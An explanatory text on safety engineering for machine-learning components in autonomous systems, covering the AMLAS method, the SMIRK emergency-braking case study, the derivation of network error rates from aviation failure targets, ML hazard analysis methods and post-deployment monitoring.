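Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) describe AMLAS, the University of York's six-stage method for this step, in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Engineers first decide which of the system's safety requirements apply to the learned component. They then write requirements for the model, prepare the data, train the model, verify it on data its developers haven't used, and test it inside the system.

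The requirements in the first stage don't depend on the technology. In one example, the component must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. The second stage makes this measurable, for instance by requiring that the box the model draws around a person be at most 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain them. Engineers must always set requirements for performance, such as how often the model is right, and for robustness, meaning how well it works on inputs that differ somewhat from its training data.

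Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied AMLAS independently of its developers. SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. When its radar finds an object on a collision course, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A hazard workshop identified two hazards, a missed pedestrian and "ghost braking", in which the car brakes for something else. The path from the first hazard to the training data was, in outline:

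| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| System-level hazard | The car doesn't brake for a pedestrian |
| System requirement | Brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Component requirement | Recognise pedestrians when the radar predicts a collision in less than four seconds |
| Performance requirement | Miss at most 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres |
| Robustness requirement | Recognise upright pedestrians whatever their pose, size or appearance |
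| Data requirement | Include pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres |

The words "only if" in the system requirement address ghost braking. To guard against it, the engineers added an anomaly detector that rejects images unlike the training data. But this can cause the opposite hazard, because the car won't brake for a real pedestrian in unusual clothing if the detector rejects the image. The input filter in the runway system creates a similar conflict.

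The hazard also became narrower. The original entry covers anyone in the car's path, but the robustness requirement covers only people who are upright. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that SMIRK isn't designed for people sitting or lying on the road. The hazard log should therefore keep that part of the hazard open or record which other system deals with it.

A requirement for 93 percent accuracy within 80 metres has a different weakness. Borg and colleagues took the figure from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance rather than calculating it from an acceptable number of collisions. They then checked through a feasibility analysis and system tests that it suited SMIRK.

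### What the system-level step contributes

A team still needs the candidate hazards when it trains a model, because errors of the same kind can differ greatly in danger. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less serious than reading it as 70 mph, although both count equally as mistakes in an accuracy score. They therefore want requirements on the outputs that matter for safety rather than generic performance measures.

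The system-level step also shows how safety depends on the driver and on components other than the model, which a team that looked only at the model would overlook. In SMIRK, a driver can still brake if the network misses a pedestrian, but cannot counteract ghost braking. If the radar fails to report an object, the network doesn't check the image, so even a perfect network couldn't prevent every missed pedestrian.

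Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the translation with stop signs. Starting from an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, engineers estimate how many signs the car will meet and how many images of each it will take. The resulting requirements for the component are that it must:

- detect a sign correctly in 95 percent of the images taken within 80 metres of it
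- report a sign that isn't there in less than 1 percent of images
- place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These become a single requirement for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines missed signs, false detections and the accuracy of the boxes. The model must also reach it across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Those ranges give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and the data must include every one that can occur.

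A combined score can hide a failure on one of the three original requirements, because fewer false detections can offset more missed signs. Paterson and colleagues warn that a single threshold is rarely enough, and they require engineers to show that their threshold satisfies all three requirements. They also list how to define precise metrics as an open question.

AMLAS has spread beyond cars. *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* covers its use in healthcare, and *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends the method to models that learn from rewards. But engineers who use AMLAS must assume that the earlier safety work identified the right requirements.

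### From a failure target to an error rate

Aviation already has numerical targets for failure conditions. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives an error rate for a neural network from one of these targets. The network detects No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis, so that the system can alert the crew before they enter a restricted area.

A missing alert is rated only minor in severity because the pilots also watch for signs, so the limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree assigns 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs the network misses. Pai halves this to allow for an average of two signs per flight, which leaves 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one missed alert in 5,000 taxi operations.

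The system examines 12 consecutive images and confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. The alert therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. Let *p* be the probability of a miss in one image, and let C(12, k) be the number of ways to choose k images from 12. If the misses are independent, the probability that the alert fails is

P = C(12, 7) × p⁷ × (1 − p)⁵ + C(12, 8) × p⁸ × (1 − p)⁴ + … + C(12, 12) × p¹²

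For *p* = 0.1 this gives about 0.00005, or one failure in 20,000. The limit of one in 5,000 corresponds to a *p* of about 0.124. Pai therefore requires the network to miss the sign in no more than 10 percent of images, which leaves some margin.

A network that is wrong in one image out of ten can thus support a system that fails far less often. An accuracy score doesn't show this, because it is measured per image, while the safety target is set per taxi operation. Accuracy also depends on how many images contain a sign. If only one in 100 does, a network that never reports a sign is 99 percent accurate. Pai avoids this problem by counting only images that contain a sign.

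The calculation depends heavily on the images being independent, but consecutive images aren't. The system must detect the sign from up to 85 metres away. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while braking. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the 12 images. If low sun hides the sign in the first image, it will probably hide it in the others.

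The table compares independent misses with the extreme case in which the network either finds the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12:

| Misses per image | Relationship between images | Alert fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Independent | 1 time in 20,000 |
| 12.4% | Independent | 1 time in 5,000 (the limit) |
| 10% | All 12 the same | 1 time in 10 |
| 0.1% | All 12 the same | 1 time in 1,000 |

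The network in the last row misses 100 times fewer images than Pai allows, yet its alerts fail five times too often.

Pai acknowledges that the images aren't independent but argues that this doesn't invalidate the requirements, because the independence assumption is used only to define them. Engineers must verify the system with realistic, correlated images. This is a reasonable answer for the requirement on whole taxi operations, which the network in the last row would fail, but not for the 10 percent requirement, which that network meets easily.

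Testing whole taxi operations takes much more data than measuring the network's error rate. Engineers would need about 15,000 independent operations without a missed alert to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate of missed alerts is within the limit. Pai calculates that measuring the network's error rate to within 0.012 takes at least 26,393 independent images. If these came in sets of 12, they would represent only about 2,200 approaches to a sign.

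The method also assumes that the camera works, that nothing else looks like a No Entry sign, and that the miss rate stays constant. Pai leaves false alarms and unusual inputs to later work, and says that leaving out false alarms makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

SMIRK requires that, in 99 percent of sequences of five consecutive images, the network miss a pedestrian at most once. If misses were independent, a 7 percent miss rate would achieve this in only about 96 percent of sequences, so the requirement is stricter than a 7 percent limit on misses. But it doesn't limit misses in the remaining 1 percent of sequences. If those sequences all came from the same few people, the network could miss one pedestrian in 100 completely and still comply.

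Some learned components estimate a quantity, such as the distance to the car in front, so a miss rate doesn't suit them. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses perception contracts, which set bounds on the error in such estimates. Rain and fog can make these errors larger. The method corrects the estimates so that a controller that would be safe with perfect perception remains safe with real perception.

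### Opening the box

A test may show that a model misses too many pedestrians without showing why. Once there is a design, analysts can look for causes inside it. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* presents a method called HILLS, which applies guidewords to the whole system, to the model's development and to the layers of the model. The researchers tried it on an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an object detector to find a dock. Three of their entries are, in outline:

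| Level | Deviation | Result | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | No action | Erratic trajectory | The camera sends no data | Add acoustic guidance |
| Development | Wrong label | Low prediction accuracy | People make labelling mistakes | Check the labels |
| Inside the model | Wrong extraction of image features | Lost image information | Unsuitable setting in a layer that condenses the image | Choose a more suitable type of layer |

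Only the erratic trajectory, in which the vehicle moves into an unsafe area, is a system-level hazard. The researchers call the other two results "latent hazards" because they can't cause an accident directly.

The method is less convincing at connecting the levels. The researchers match guidewords, so "no localisation" in the development analysis might be connected with "no action" in the system analysis. They acknowledge that this works only when analysts choose the same words. They also propose a Bayesian network, a diagram that attaches probabilities to causes and effects, but their example uses invented probabilities. An analyst can connect the levels more directly by asking how each inner fault would change the vehicle's behaviour.

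In *AI Hazard Management*, Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023) start from a list of 24 "AI hazards" instead of guidewords. The list includes incorrect labels, overfitting, poor documentation and data drift (a change in the inputs after training). They define these hazards as root causes, so most belong in the causes column of a hazard log. For each one, they record when it can arise in the system's life, whether it is technical, social or procedural, and whether it concerns the software or the wider application. This helps a team decide who should deal with it and when.

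Their pedestrian example shows how a cause in the model's development relates to a system-level hazard. They cite evidence that standard detectors recognise light-skinned pedestrians better than dark-skinned ones. The cause may be unrepresentative training data, or a design choice such as how the developers scored errors during training. Either cause would belong under the hazard "the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian", with a note that dark-skinned pedestrians are at greater risk.

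An average can hide such a difference. If 80 percent of the people in the test images had light skin, a detector could recognise 95 percent of those people and 85 percent of the rest, and score 93 percent overall. SMIRK's tests couldn't reveal a difference between skin tones, because the engineers could vary only gender and age when choosing people from the simulator's catalogue, in which all the children were boys.

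### When the design reveals a new hazard

Examining a model mostly reveals new causes of hazards already on the list, but it sometimes reveals a new hazard. Hawkins and colleagues tell engineers to analyse the model's outputs in detail and report any new failure modes to the team responsible for the system-level assessment.

Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis. After deployment, users found hazardous conditions that the initial analysis had missed. In one, the system correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the tissue on its map, so a clinician who relied on the map could underestimate the extent of the disease. The discovery led the team to re-evaluate its original hazard analysis.

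A preliminary list based on the function "detect cancer" would include missed cancers and false alarms, but not this case. The map adds a second function, "mark the affected tissue". Once analysts know about this function, they can find the missing hazard by applying the guideword "part of", without examining the network. A team can therefore find some hazards earlier by repeating the black-box analysis whenever the design gains a new output.

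### Keeping the list current

As analysts add findings from inside the design, the same hazard may appear more than once. In the underwater study, the erratic trajectory is listed under several parts of the system. The researchers suggest that such a hazard may occur more often and deserve priority, but the number of entries also depends on how finely they divided the system. It is better to merge the entries into one hazard and keep each cause linked to it.

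Schnitzer and colleagues require a documented reason for including or excluding each cause. Their example is a neural network that warns of a type of electrical fault that can start wildfires. They ruled out discriminatory bias because the network's only data are voltages and currents. If a later version also used customers' addresses to decide which faults to repair first, the team would have to reconsider that exclusion. They also set aside deliberate attacks on the input because of the effort an attack would take, a judgement that could become outdated even if the network didn't change.

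The study simulated the process through four hours of interviews with the project's lead data scientist and domain expert, and discussed only four of the 24 causes. It shows that a team can follow the steps, but it didn't measure whether the network became safer.

A change to the model can invalidate earlier evidence even if nobody retrains it. In an example from Paterson and colleagues, engineers prepare a model for the car's computer by converting it to a lighter format that stores its internal numbers less precisely. They then have to repeat the verification tests on that computer. AMLAS also requires engineers to repeat the deployment stage for every update.

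New surroundings can have the same effect. The electrical fault detector may perform differently in a region with a different climate, so Schnitzer and colleagues propose retraining it with local data and checking periodically for drift. SMIRK's operating domain is limited to clear days on rural roads with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Extending it to night driving would reopen the missed-pedestrian entry, and allowing other traffic would make ghost braking more dangerous. If SMIRK were used in a driverless car, there would be no driver to brake when the network misses someone.

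Paterson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring after deployment. Online monitoring checks whether the component still meets its requirements, and offline monitoring looks for changes that make the requirements unsuitable. Online monitoring could detect a rising miss rate, but detecting the incomplete tissue map required offline monitoring because no requirement covered it.

After an update, engineers need to compare the results for each group and condition in the hazard log before keeping an entry closed, even if the overall score has improved. A new version might recognise 94 percent of pedestrians instead of 93 but miss more children than the old one.
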